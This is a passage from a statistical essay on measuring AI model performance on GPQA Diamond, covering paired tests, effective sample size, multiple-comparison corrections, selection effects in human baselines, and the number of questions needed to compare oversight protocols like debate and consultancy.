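A second example rearranges the formula to find how many questions an experimenter needs to detect a 3-point difference. Miller gets 969 and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. The experimenter chooses the significance level, the power and the 3-point difference. For the other inputs, Miller assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, that the two models' chances are moderately correlated, and that there is no answer noise. If each model answered each question once, with the noise from the 198-question example, the experimenter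 would need nearly 3,900 questions.

Miller also makes an arithmetic mistake in deriving the value 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Each model's variance is 1/12, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, while 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. With 1/12, the detectable differences on 198 questions are 12.9 points for one run, 6.8 for ten and 5.7 for unlimited runs, and the second example needs 727 questions instead of 969. With either value, 198 questions are too few to detect small differences.

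Measurements on real models suggest that averaging over runs may help more than in Miller's example. His inputs make the question part of the paired standard error 58% as large as the answer part. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that it was typically less than half as large. For two versions of one model trained from the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. There, averaging the results over five successive training checkpoints raised the gap from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5, from inconclusive to clear. Wang also works out how large an observed gap must be for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when a model scores 50%:

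| Comparison | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

These thresholds apply to the observed gap. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large. The last row applies to typical pairs of language models, which tend to get the same questions wrong because they are trained on similar data with similar methods. The errors of a model and a human judge may overlap much less.

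With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A model that is right 61% of the time on every true-or-false question will eventually test as significantly better than one that is right 60% of the time. Yet both would score 100% if they could answer by majority vote over many attempts. Wang therefore recommends a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

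Several popular power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and a user may try to adjust their output for pairing by multiplying it by (1 − *r*). Kotawala shows that this gives only half the required number of questions for three of the five tools and formulas tested: a standard textbook formula, the program G*Power and a package for the language R. These three return the number per group, which leaves out a factor of two that the paired variance contains. In the worked example, the shortcut gives about 230 questions instead of 458, so a set of 198 would look almost large enough.

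Kotawala also mistakenly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, although *ω*² already subtracts the covariance between the models. The comparison with a truly unpaired formula is still useful because it shows how much pairing helps. Across 40 pairs of results from open models, the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions.

### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

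A p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence of a difference, but it is not evidence that the two systems are equally good. The paired interval in the example includes a 10-point lead for the first system. *VeriContest* (2026), which compared models on 1,006 programming problems, found no detectable difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one task (p = 0.45) and cautions that this does not imply they are equivalent.

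Even a tied score is weak evidence that two systems are equal. If the 30 discordant questions had split 15 to 15, the paired interval would have run from −5.4 to +5.4 points. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 1,455 questions at the same rate of disagreement. To argue for equality, an experimenter should choose in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin on either side of zero. A set the size of Diamond can rarely support a claim of equality within 2 or 3 points.

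Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this in a method for checking whether retraining has changed a model's behaviour. When the method detects no change, the result includes how large a change could still have gone unnoticed. Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The same test is easy to run on Diamond, where chance differences can be surprisingly large. Going by the 64 runs that Zhu and colleagues made with a 32-billion-parameter model, two single runs of that model would differ by 10 questions or more about one time in eight.

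### Comparing many pairs at once

At a 5% significance level, equally good systems will appear to differ in up to one test out of 20. Comparing every pair of *m* models on a leaderboard takes *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ 2 tests, which is 9,453 for the 138 entries on Vals AI's Diamond leaderboard. If all the models were equally good, up to about 470 of these tests would show a significant difference on average.

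The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same guarantee, a chance of at most 5% of making any false finding. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ *m*, where *m* is now the number of tests, the second with 0.05 ÷ (*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is even less strict. It limits the expected share of findings that are false, which suits an exploratory search through many pairs. *CADEngBench* applied Holm's method to the 28 pairs formed by its eight models. After the correction, 17 pairs still differed significantly on one measure, but none did on another that had fewer comparable tasks. *CADEngBench* rightly attributes the latter result to insufficient evidence.

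*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) shows how much the correction can change. It tested all 36 pairs among nine models, using their published scores on MMLU, whose test set has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after Holm's correction. These were gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. A simple calculation from the same scores gives each an uncorrected p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, so all three would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the tests were unpaired. A paired test on the individual answers might well have separated some of these models.

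Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. For ten models and their 45 pairs, Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction multiplies the required number of questions by about 2.14. With 198 questions and the worked example's rate of disagreement, the minimum detectable difference rises from 7.7 points to about 11. Even a much larger set can be too small to separate closely ranked models. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 questions, but four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of one leaderboard were too small to detect with 80% power. An experimenter with a small set does better to choose one or two comparisons in advance and test only those.

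Free software now handles most of this work. The Python library evalci, which Chandrahas describes, takes a table of results by question and returns the difference, a confidence interval and a p-value, with Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction for comparing many models. It uses the exact McNemar test below 25 discordant questions and a corrected approximation above that. Both give a p-value of 0.10 for the worked example. Its power function needs more care, because the default formula is unpaired and gives about 1,500 questions where a paired comparison needs 458. A slower simulation mode accounts for the same questions tending to be hard for both systems. Kotawala's package llm-power does the paired calculation directly, and Bowyer and colleagues provide their Bayesian methods in the library bayes_evals. Paired analysis with any of these tools requires results for individual questions,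 so others can't make this more sensitive comparison when developers publish only total scores.

### Errors that the usual margins leave out

Published margins of error often cover only part of the uncertainty. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 computer tasks, because its error bars are based only on repeated runs of the same tasks and so leave out question noise. An error bar calculated this way would be about a third too short for the 32-billion-parameter model on Diamond. Wang criticises the report on Meta's Llama 3 models for the opposite fault, because its unpaired intervals make comparisons between models look less certain than they are.

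*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the criticism to choices made before the first run, such as the prompt's wording and the model that grades the answers. For safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for these choices. Adding data doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt covered the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had narrowed around the average for that one set-up. Messing also reanalysed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, adding variation between the programs that connect a model to its tools. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, and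 the corrected ones separated none. He lists Vals AI among the testers whose error estimates reflect only repeated runs.

The figure of 53% to 70% should not be applied to Diamond, because most of the extra variance in the safety application came from disagreement between the models that graded the answers, and Diamond has an answer key. On MMLU, which also has an answer key, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance to the questions and only 2.7% to prompt wording. Oversight experiments that use a language model as the judge are more exposed to this extra variance, because a different judge might reach different verdicts on the same questions.

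## When 198 questions count as fewer

The margins so far treat Diamond's 198 questions as independent, but questions can be related. One author may write several questions on the same narrow topic or with the same kind of trap. A system that gets one of them right is more likely to get the others right, so each further answer adds less information. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information as the data. For related questions, it is usually smaller than the number of questions.

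### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike the results are on questions from the same source, such as an author, a reading passage or a template. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between sources. At 0, two questions by the same author are no more alike than any other two. At 1, a system gets all of an author's questions right or all of them wrong. If each source supplies *m* questions,

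design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective sample size = *n* ÷ design effect

The formula comes from adding up the *m* scores from one source. The variance of that sum contains *m* variances, one per question, and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *ρ* times as large as a variance. If the questions were independent, the covariances would be zero, so correlation multiplies the variance of the sum by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

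Suppose 33 authors each wrote six of the 198 questions. The number of authors and the correlations below are assumptions, not measurements of GPQA.

| Assumed correlation | Spread of accuracy between authors (points) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin at 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 198 | ±5.6 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 1.25 | 158 | ±6.2 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.5 | 132 | ±6.8 |
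| 0.2 | 18 | 2 | 99 | ±7.9 |

The second column shows how much the system's true accuracy varies from one author's questions to another's, as a standard deviation. This helps in judging which correlations are plausible.

Extra questions from the same authors help less and less. With 33 authors and a within-author correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 33 ÷ 0.1 = 330, however many questions each author writes.

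The effective sample size shrinks further when some authors write more questions than others. In that case, *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the authors' squared question counts, divided by *n*. According to *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), one author wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. If one author had written 48 of Diamond's questions and 30 others had written five each, a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to 81.

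The same study found that models trained on some authors' OpenBookQA questions did up to 23 points worse on questions by other authors than on a random split. Questions by the same author evidently share features. But those models had trained on OpenBookQA itself and could learn its authors' habits, so the drop does not show how large *ρ* would be for a general-purpose model on Diamond.

Clustering by author matters only under the population reading, where the score stands for more than these 198 questions.

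### Correlations measured on real question sets

An evaluator who knows which questions share a source can calculate the standard error without assuming a correlation. Miller recommends a clustered standard error. To compute it, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences within each source. The evaluator then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the set carries about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one.

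Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many small tests from larger pools of problems. One pool was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school mathematics templates. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were instead ten variants of each of ten templates, with the same mix of difficulty, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, which makes the 100 problems statistically equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

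The ordinary 95% interval does not reflect this. It stayed at about ±7 points in both cases, but it contained the target in 99% of draws from 100 templates and only 51% of draws from 10 templates.

The simple formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was about 3.5. The draws from 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, so they overlapped and varied less than draws from an unlimited supply would have. Correcting for this raises the predicted factor to 3.49, compared with a measured 3.52.

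The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 code repositories. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, the median correlation within repositories was 0.034. Even so, 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, against 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. Those 40 clustered tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. After Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.012.

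*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) presents a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions that shared a rule were so highly correlated that the roughly 5,000 questions had an effective sample size of about 130, which is smaller than Diamond's 198 questions.

| Question set | What related questions share | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
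| SWE-bench Verified | Code repository | 0.03 | Qiu |
| RACE-H | Reading passage | about 0.09 | Calculated from Miller |
| MGSM | One question in ten languages | about 0.28 | Calculated from Miller |
| DROP | Reading passage | about 0.54 | Calculated from Miller |
| GSM-Symbolic | Template | 0.74 | Qiu |
| DiagnosticIQ | Maintenance rule | 0.90 | *DiagnosticIQ* |

Questions written by the same expert probably belong nearer the top of this table than the bottom, since an author normally writes different questions rather than variants of one. This is a guess, but a project that recorded who wrote each question could check it.

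The correlation *ρ* has to be estimated from the same quantity that the experiment scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined a model's raw scores on 11,873 reading questions and found almost no correlation between scores within the same paragraph. The correlation rose to 0.064 when the paper counted only whether each score fell in the top tenth. An oversight experiment that reports right and wrong answers should therefore estimate *ρ* from those answers, not from the judges' stated confidence.

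Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are few sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals were too narrow on small sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied texts by the same writer and found that an accurate interval needs both the effective sample size and a multiplier larger than 1.96 that reflects the number of sources. For ten sources, the multiplier is typically 2.26. Qiu instead took the correlation from earlier results and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage on GSM-Symbolic with ten templates to 93%.

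The formula fits whenever some grouping explains part of the variance, so a good fit does not prove that shared sources are the cause. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, which has no source labels. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty and drew from 12 groups at a time. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.14 times as large as with a fixed mix, and it was 2.87 times as large. The extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty. When every draw had the same mix, ordinary intervals were wide enough.

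The same mistake is easy to make with Diamond. Chemists write the chemistry questions, so if a model is weak in chemistry, its results will seem correlated within authors even if individual authors make no difference. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing authors within the same subject.

### Answer orders, protocols and judges

Oversight experiments often reuse their material, which adds further dependence, some of it already present in the question set. Twenty-two writers produced the questions for *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension set common in debate research, and each passage has ten questions from each of two writers. An experimenter who needs 200 questions will learn more from one question on each of 200 passages than from all 20 questions on each of ten.

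Judges may favour an answer because of its position, so an experimenter may show every question twice with the answers swapped. On Diamond, this produces 396 verdicts but still only 198 questions. The experimenter should average the two verdicts on each question, giving a score of 0, ½ or 1, and calculate the standard error from the 198 averages. Assuming 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6 between the two verdicts, the 95% margin of error is 6.1 points. Treating all 396 verdicts as independent would give 4.8 points, and using a single order would give 6.8.

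The correlation can also be negative. A judge who always picks the first answer gets exactly one of the two verdicts right on every question, so the correlation is −1 and the design effect is zero. Every question then averages to one half, and the estimate of the judge's accuracy has no noise. Swapping the answers is therefore most useful when the judge strongly favors one position. Kenton and colleagues found that swapping reduced variance only slightly, and they consider a random order sufficient. The same averaging suits consultancy when the consultant argues once for each answer.

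Repeated verdicts by a model judge also need averaging, and they may add very little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten to twenty ratings raised that number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

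Reusing a question under several protocols is an advantage because it allows a paired comparison. *Who Gets Named* (2026) shows why the design effect must match the quantity being estimated. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent answers for estimating an overall rate. But comparisons between models were more precise because every model had answered every prompt, so widening their intervals by that design effect would have been a mistake.

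An experimenter who resamples the data to get an interval should draw whole questions, each with its results under every protocol. *AMEL* (2026) did this in a study of whether earlier messages sway a model's judgments. It had 8,387 scores from 63 items. The correlation within items was just 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, that reduced the effective sample size to about 870.

The differences between protocols on each question can still cluster by author, for example if debate helps more with one author's style of question. Miller gives a paired version of the clustered standard error, which applies the same steps to these differences.

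**One judge answering many questions.** People differ in knowledge and care, so resampling should draw whole judges, keeping each judge's answers together. Suppose ten people each judge 20 different questions and get 60% right overall. If the correlation within judges is 0.05 (again an assumption), their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The design effect is 1.95, so the 200 verdicts carry as much information as about 103 independent ones. With the multiplier of 2.26 for ten judges, the margin of error is 10.9 points, compared with 6.8 for 200 independent verdicts.

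Human baselines have the same problem. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, human evaluators answered LitQA2 questions in quizzes of 20 to 40. Their 266 answers would fill only 7 to 13 quizzes, so the human score may come from about a dozen people or fewer.

If several judges also answer each question, two verdicts can share a judge or a question, and the analysis must account for both kinds of overlap. The experimenter can resample judges and questions together or fit a model with a term for each. Giving every judge a similar number of questions under each protocol also helps, because differences in judges' general ability then largely cancel out of the comparison.

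### Scores by subject

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that Diamond has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology, so a score for one subject has a much wider margin of error than the total score. The example below assumes 158 correct answers out of 198, with nearly the same accuracy in each subject, and uses Wilson intervals.

| Subject | Questions | 95% margin at 50% accuracy (points) | Example score | Wilson interval |
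|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | ±10.6 | 69 correct (80.2%) | 70.6% to 87.3% |
| Chemistry | 93 | ±10.2 | 74 correct (79.6%) | 70.3% to 86.5% |
| Biology | 19 | ±22.5 | 15 correct (78.9%) | 56.7% to 91.5% |
| All | 198 | ±7.0 | 158 correct (79.8%) | 73.7% to 84.8% |

Even a perfect score on the 19 biology questions would be compatible with a true accuracy of 83%. If only a few biologists wrote those questions, the effective sample size is probably smaller than 19.

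*IsoSci* (2026) gives intervals by subject. In biology, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 57.9% (36.8% to 78.9%) and GPT-4o-mini scored 36.8% (15.8% to 57.9%). This 21-point gap is four questions. A gap between two single runs must be at least six questions, or 32 percentage points in biology, to be significant.

Comparisons between subjects are weaker than comparisons between systems because each subject has different questions, so the results can't be paired. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that every reasoning model it tested scored more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. If a model scored 90% in physics and 65% in each of the others, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points for chemistry and 22 for biology, making the chemistry gap clearly significant and the biology gap barely so. Finding the same gap in several models adds less support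 than it seems to, since they all answered the same 19 biology questions. On those questions, *IsoSci* found gaps of only 7 to 13 points between physics and biology for o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Biology also has little influence on the total. A model that improved from 50% to 100% in biology would gain less than 5 points on Diamond. An evaluator could give the three subjects equal weight, but this would make the overall score depend heavily on the 19 biology questions. The effective sample size would drop from 198 to about 120, and the margin at 80% accuracy would grow from 5.6 to 7.2 points.

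Finer divisions can still show very large differences. *Theoria* (2026) tested a system that either certifies a solution or declines to, using 65 Diamond questions from 11 subfields. It certified all seven solutions in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. An exact test comparing those two subfields gives a p-value of 0.002. But they stand out as extremes among the 11, and a Bonferroni correction for all 55 pairs of subfields raises the p-value to 0.12.

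## Why human accuracy on a filtered subset is misleading

Claiming that an AI model beats human experts on GPQA Diamond requires a human score for comparison. The validators' answers provide one, but those answers also determined which questions went into Diamond. A question was more likely to stay if an expert happened to pick the right option and less likely if an expert slipped, so the validators' scores on the remaining questions are partly inflated by luck. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises when a team selects questions using the same answers it then reports.

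The selection effect raises experts' scores and lowers non-experts' scores. Unlike sampling noise, which can move a score in either direction and shrinks as the number of questions grows, this effect is as large with 10,000 questions as with 198.

### Illustration 1: two experts who must both be right

Suppose experts have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set and a 40% chance for each question in the other half, so they average 65%. Two experts answer every question independently, and the team keeps a question only if both are right.

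Both experts will be right on 81% of the easier questions (0.9 × 0.9) and 16% of the harder ones (0.4 × 0.4). Out of 1,000 questions, 405 easier ones and 80 harder ones survive. The two experts score 100% on these 485 questions, as the filter guarantees. New experts of the same ability would score

(405 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.4) ÷ 485 = 82%

The filter partly worked, because it removed most of the harder questions and raised true expert accuracy from 65% to 82%. The remaining 18 points of the 100% score on the filtered set are due to luck, which new experts would not repeat.

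How much luck inflates the selecting experts' score depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If experts had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the filter would remove questions at random, and new experts would still score 65% on the rest. If experts always answered the same 65% of the questions correctly and always missed the others, new experts would score 100% on the rest. The selecting experts score 100% in both cases, so their score can't be used to tell which case applies.

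The share of questions that pass is more informative. Write *p* for the experts' chance of success on a question and E for an average over all the questions. New experts would score E(*p*³) ÷ E(*p*²) on the kept questions. Two answers per question are enough to estimate E(*p*), the overall accuracy, and E(*p*²), the share on which both experts are right, but not E(*p*³). They still limit the result to a range:

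lowest = E(*p*²) ÷ E(*p*)

highest = 1 − (E(*p*) − E(*p*²))² ÷ [E(*p*²) × (1 − E(*p*))]

In the illustration, E(*p*) is 0.65 and E(*p*²) is 0.485, so new experts would score between 75% and 84%. The lower limit is how often one expert is right on the questions the other got right. A team that kept its validators' individual answers could calculate both limits without paying for more work, although on a small set each limit would have its own margin of error.

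### Illustration 2: three non-experts who only guess

Suppose three non-experts know nothing and guess among four options, and the team keeps a question if at most one of them is right. The chance that none is right and the chance that exactly one is right are both 27/64, so we expect no correct guesses on half the kept questions and one out of three on the other half. The non-experts therefore appear to score 16.7%, while new guessers would average 25% on the same questions.

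The filter alone produces this 16.7% score, though on an unfiltered test a score this far below chance would suggest that the wrong options were tempting. The 95% margin is about 2.3 points with 198 kept questions and about 0.3 points with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the 25% that new guessers would score, so a larger set makes the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

Applied together, the two filters can make experts appear more accurate than non-experts even when they are not. If both groups had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, experts would score 100% on the kept questions and non-experts 22%. Only about 10% of the questions would be kept, compared with 36% for GPQA, so the effect there was less extreme. Still, a large gap between the validators' scores on a filtered subset is not good evidence that the subset suits oversight experiments, which need questions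 that experts really can answer and judges can't.

The error can also distort an experiment's results. Suppose an experimenter took the 16.7% as the judges' unaided accuracy and then gave new judges a useless assistant. If the new judges also guessed, they would score about 25%, an apparent gain of about 8 points. The experimenter can avoid this by measuring the judges' accuracy without the assistant in a new test.

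### The human scores in circulation

At least four expert scores circulate for GPQA. On all 546 questions, before any filtering, experts scored about 65% and non-experts about 34%. On the filtered Diamond subset, the same validators scored about 81% and 22%. Only one of the four expert scores comes from new people answering Diamond. OpenAI recruited these experts, who had PhDs, for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. They scored 69.7%, which Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, quoting a Nature news story, gives as just under 70%.

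| Experts | Non-experts | Questions | Who answered | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 34% | All 546 | GPQA's validators | No |
| 74% | – | All 546 | The same experts, with admitted mistakes counted as correct | No |
| 81% | 22% | Diamond | GPQA's validators | Yes |
| 69.7% | – | Diamond | Experts recruited by OpenAI | No |

Experts scored 65% on the unfiltered questions and non-experts scored 34%, a real gap of 31 points. But these scores measure agreement with the answer key, and some of the unfiltered questions have wrong keys. An expert who rightly rejected a wrong key was marked as mistaken, so 65% probably understates what the experts knew.

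Experts agreed with the question writers on 65% of answers and admitted a mistake in about a quarter of the other 35%. Counting those mistakes as correct gives 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%. This figure estimates the share of questions with an answer that experts can agree on. It is a poor measure of how experts perform, since a model gets no credit for recognising its mistakes afterwards. The flaws were in the experts' answers, so *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) is wrong to describe 74% as the score after leaving out questions that the experts found flawed.

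Expert accuracy on the filtered subset is 81% rather than 100% because the filter allowed questions on which one expert had made a clear mistake, and those mistakes still count as wrong answers. If the figure averages two answers per question, it corresponds to 322 correct answers out of 396, so 74 of the 198 questions (37%) were included under this exception. The filter also made a score below 50% impossible. The 81% therefore mainly reflects how often the team used the exception. Without it, they would have reported 100% on a smaller set.

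Non-experts scored 22% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, but that doesn't mean new non-experts would do worse than guessing. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly, so their score could not have exceeded 33.3%. If non-experts had the same 34% chance on every GPQA question, this filter alone would have reduced their score to about 20%. The drop from 34% to 22% is therefore no evidence that Diamond is harder for non-experts than the rest of GPQA, and new non-experts might well score close to 34%.

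OpenAI's experts scored 69.7%. They presumably had no part in building GPQA, so the filter did not favour them. Their score matches 138 correct answers out of 198, which suggests one answer per question. If so, the Wilson interval runs from 63.0% to 75.7%. The score is almost 12 points below the validators' 81%. A selection effect would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap may also reflect other differences between the groups. GPQA matched its experts to each question's field and paid large bonuses to at least some of its validators, whereas OpenAI's experts may have been less closely matched or less motivated.

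### How the wider set's 65% became a Diamond score

Many descriptions of Diamond give human scores from the wider set. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as the 198 most challenging questions, on which PhD experts score 65% and non-experts 34%. Zhong and colleagues give the same two numbers for Diamond right after explaining that it contains only questions both experts answered correctly. Under that rule, the experts' score must be 100%. The non-experts' 34% is also impossible because it exceeds the 33.3% limit.

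The confusion probably began with the GPQA paper. Its abstract introduces a set of 448 questions, then reports accuracies of 65% for expert validators and 34% for non-experts, which were measured on a larger set of 546. Readers who know that researchers mostly use the Diamond subset can easily assume the figures apply to Diamond instead.

Some websites list several human baselines on the same page. LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, gives the 65% and 34% figures for the 198 questions, then 74% and 81.3% further down. It also lists the best models at 94.3%, 24 points ahead of PhD experts, which implies another baseline of about 70%. Steel.dev lists a human score of about 69% above a description that gives 65%.

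The choice of baseline matters most for models with middling scores. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on Diamond, which matches human experts if compared with the misplaced baseline. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That average is well below every expert score in the table.

### The 2024 claim that a model had passed human experts

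OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 was the first model to outscore the company's recruited experts on Diamond. With one answer per question, o1 scored 77.3% (153 of 198). News coverage often gave 78%, which was its score when it answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. The single-answer score is the fairer comparison with a person who answers once.

The table below compares it with each expert score. The intervals are unpaired and treat every question as independent.

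| Expert baseline | o1's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, all 546 questions | +12.3 | +5 to +19 |
| 74%, all 546 questions | +3.3 | −4 to +10 |
| 69.7%, Diamond, new experts | +7.6 | −1 to +16 |
| 81.3%, Diamond, GPQA's validators | −4.0 | −11 to +3 |

The only clearly significant lead is over the experts' 65%, but that comparison is invalid because the experts answered a different set of questions, including many that the filter later removed for lack of expert agreement. The shortfall against the validators' 81.3% is no more meaningful, because the filter inflated that score.

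OpenAI's own comparison is the right one to make. In it, o1 leads the experts by 15 questions, with a p-value of about 0.09. Without a prior preference either way, the probability that o1 was more accurate than these experts is about 96%. OpenAI's claim was probably true, but these totals don't establish it at the usual standard of significance.

A paired test might have shown whether o1's 15-question lead over the experts was significant, but OpenAI announced the result without the experts' individual answers. The test depends on how many questions only one of the two answered correctly. If o1's successes were unrelated to the experts', there would have been about 78 such questions, too many for a 15-question lead to be significant. With about 50 or fewer, the lead would have been significant.

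A claim about PhD experts in general also has to allow for differences between people. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many experts took part. If ten experts each answered about 20 questions, and their results varied as much as in the earlier example of ten judges, the margin of error on their score would grow from about 6 points to 10. The evidence for o1's lead would then be much weaker.

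The result also depended heavily on physics, where o1 scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. On the chemistry and biology questions together, it averaged about 65.5%, below the experts' overall 69.7%. The experts may have found those subjects harder too, but without their scores by subject, it is unclear whether o1 did better than chemists at chemistry. OpenAI wrote only that o1 was more proficient at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

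Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, names a different model, OpenAI's o3, as the first to exceed human experts on Diamond, with a score of 87.7% in late 2024. The two accounts disagree because Stanford HAI uses the validators' 81.2% as its baseline. That baseline is inflated, but o3 did exceed it, since the Wilson interval for o3's score runs from 82.4% to 91.6%.

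The best models now outscore the experts whichever human baseline is used. Stanford HAI reports that the best score reached 93% in 2025. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which is 15 points above the validators' score and nearly 27 above that of OpenAI's experts. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error, even if only ten experts took part.

Current models therefore do better on Diamond than the individual specialists who have taken it. A panel of specialists who could confer and spend days on the questions would probably score higher than those individuals, but none of the four baselines measures the accuracy of such a panel.

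### New validators and what they cost

To get an unbiased human score, a team has to settle on the final subset first and then recruit people whose answers weren't used to choose it. At the earlier estimate of $58 per answer, this would cost about $11,500 for Diamond, roughly a tenth of what GPQA cost to build. If the new experts scored 75%, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points. A random sample of 100 questions would cost $5,800 and give a margin of about 8.5 points. A new non-expert score would cost about the same.

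The team could instead collect an extra expert answer to every question before filtering and not use it in the filter. That also gives an unbiased score, but at the same price it would cost almost $32,000 for GPQA's 546 questions, because most of the answers would be to questions that the filter removes.

*SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments. For the human baseline, the organisers recruited people other than the experts who built the test and gave them tasks in their own fields. The published percentages fit a group of 39, of whom 29 had doctorates, seven had master's degrees and three had bachelor's degrees. Participants answered each question, explained their reasoning and stated their confidence, then answered again with background information, as the models did.

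New experts can also check the answer key, but the same people should not then supply the human score. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) built a set of correct and flawed solutions from Diamond and left out questions that its newly hired experts considered incorrect or indeterminate. This check was useful because two experts can agree with a wrong key, so a flawed question can pass the original filter. *FindTheFlaws* cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's answers are correct. But once a team drops questions because of the new experts' judgments, those experts are part of the filter too. Their accuracy on the remaining questions would be too high for the same reason as before, so the team would need another group to measure human accuracy.

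A human score is also hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Such details are often missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined reports on 101 tests of models that work with images. Of these reports, 49 included a human baseline, and only one of the 49 gave a time limit. For a filtered subset, readers also need to know whether the participants' answers were used to choose the questions.

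## Comparing oversight protocols on one or two hundred questions

Suppose that debate really makes judges 5 percentage points more accurate than consultancy does, and that 30% of the questions are discordant, meaning the judge gets them right under only one protocol. The judge is then right only under debate on 17.5% of all questions, and only under consultancy on 12.5%. If judges get 60% right after consultancy, debate removes an eighth of their errors, which is a useful improvement.

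An experiment on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would probably miss a true 5-point difference between two protocols. The paired standard error is 3.9 points, so the observed gap must reach 7.6 points to be significant, which would happen only about 25% of the time. The experiment needs about 930 questions for 80% power. At GPQA's $606 per question that survived validation, the extra 730 or so would cost almost $450,000.

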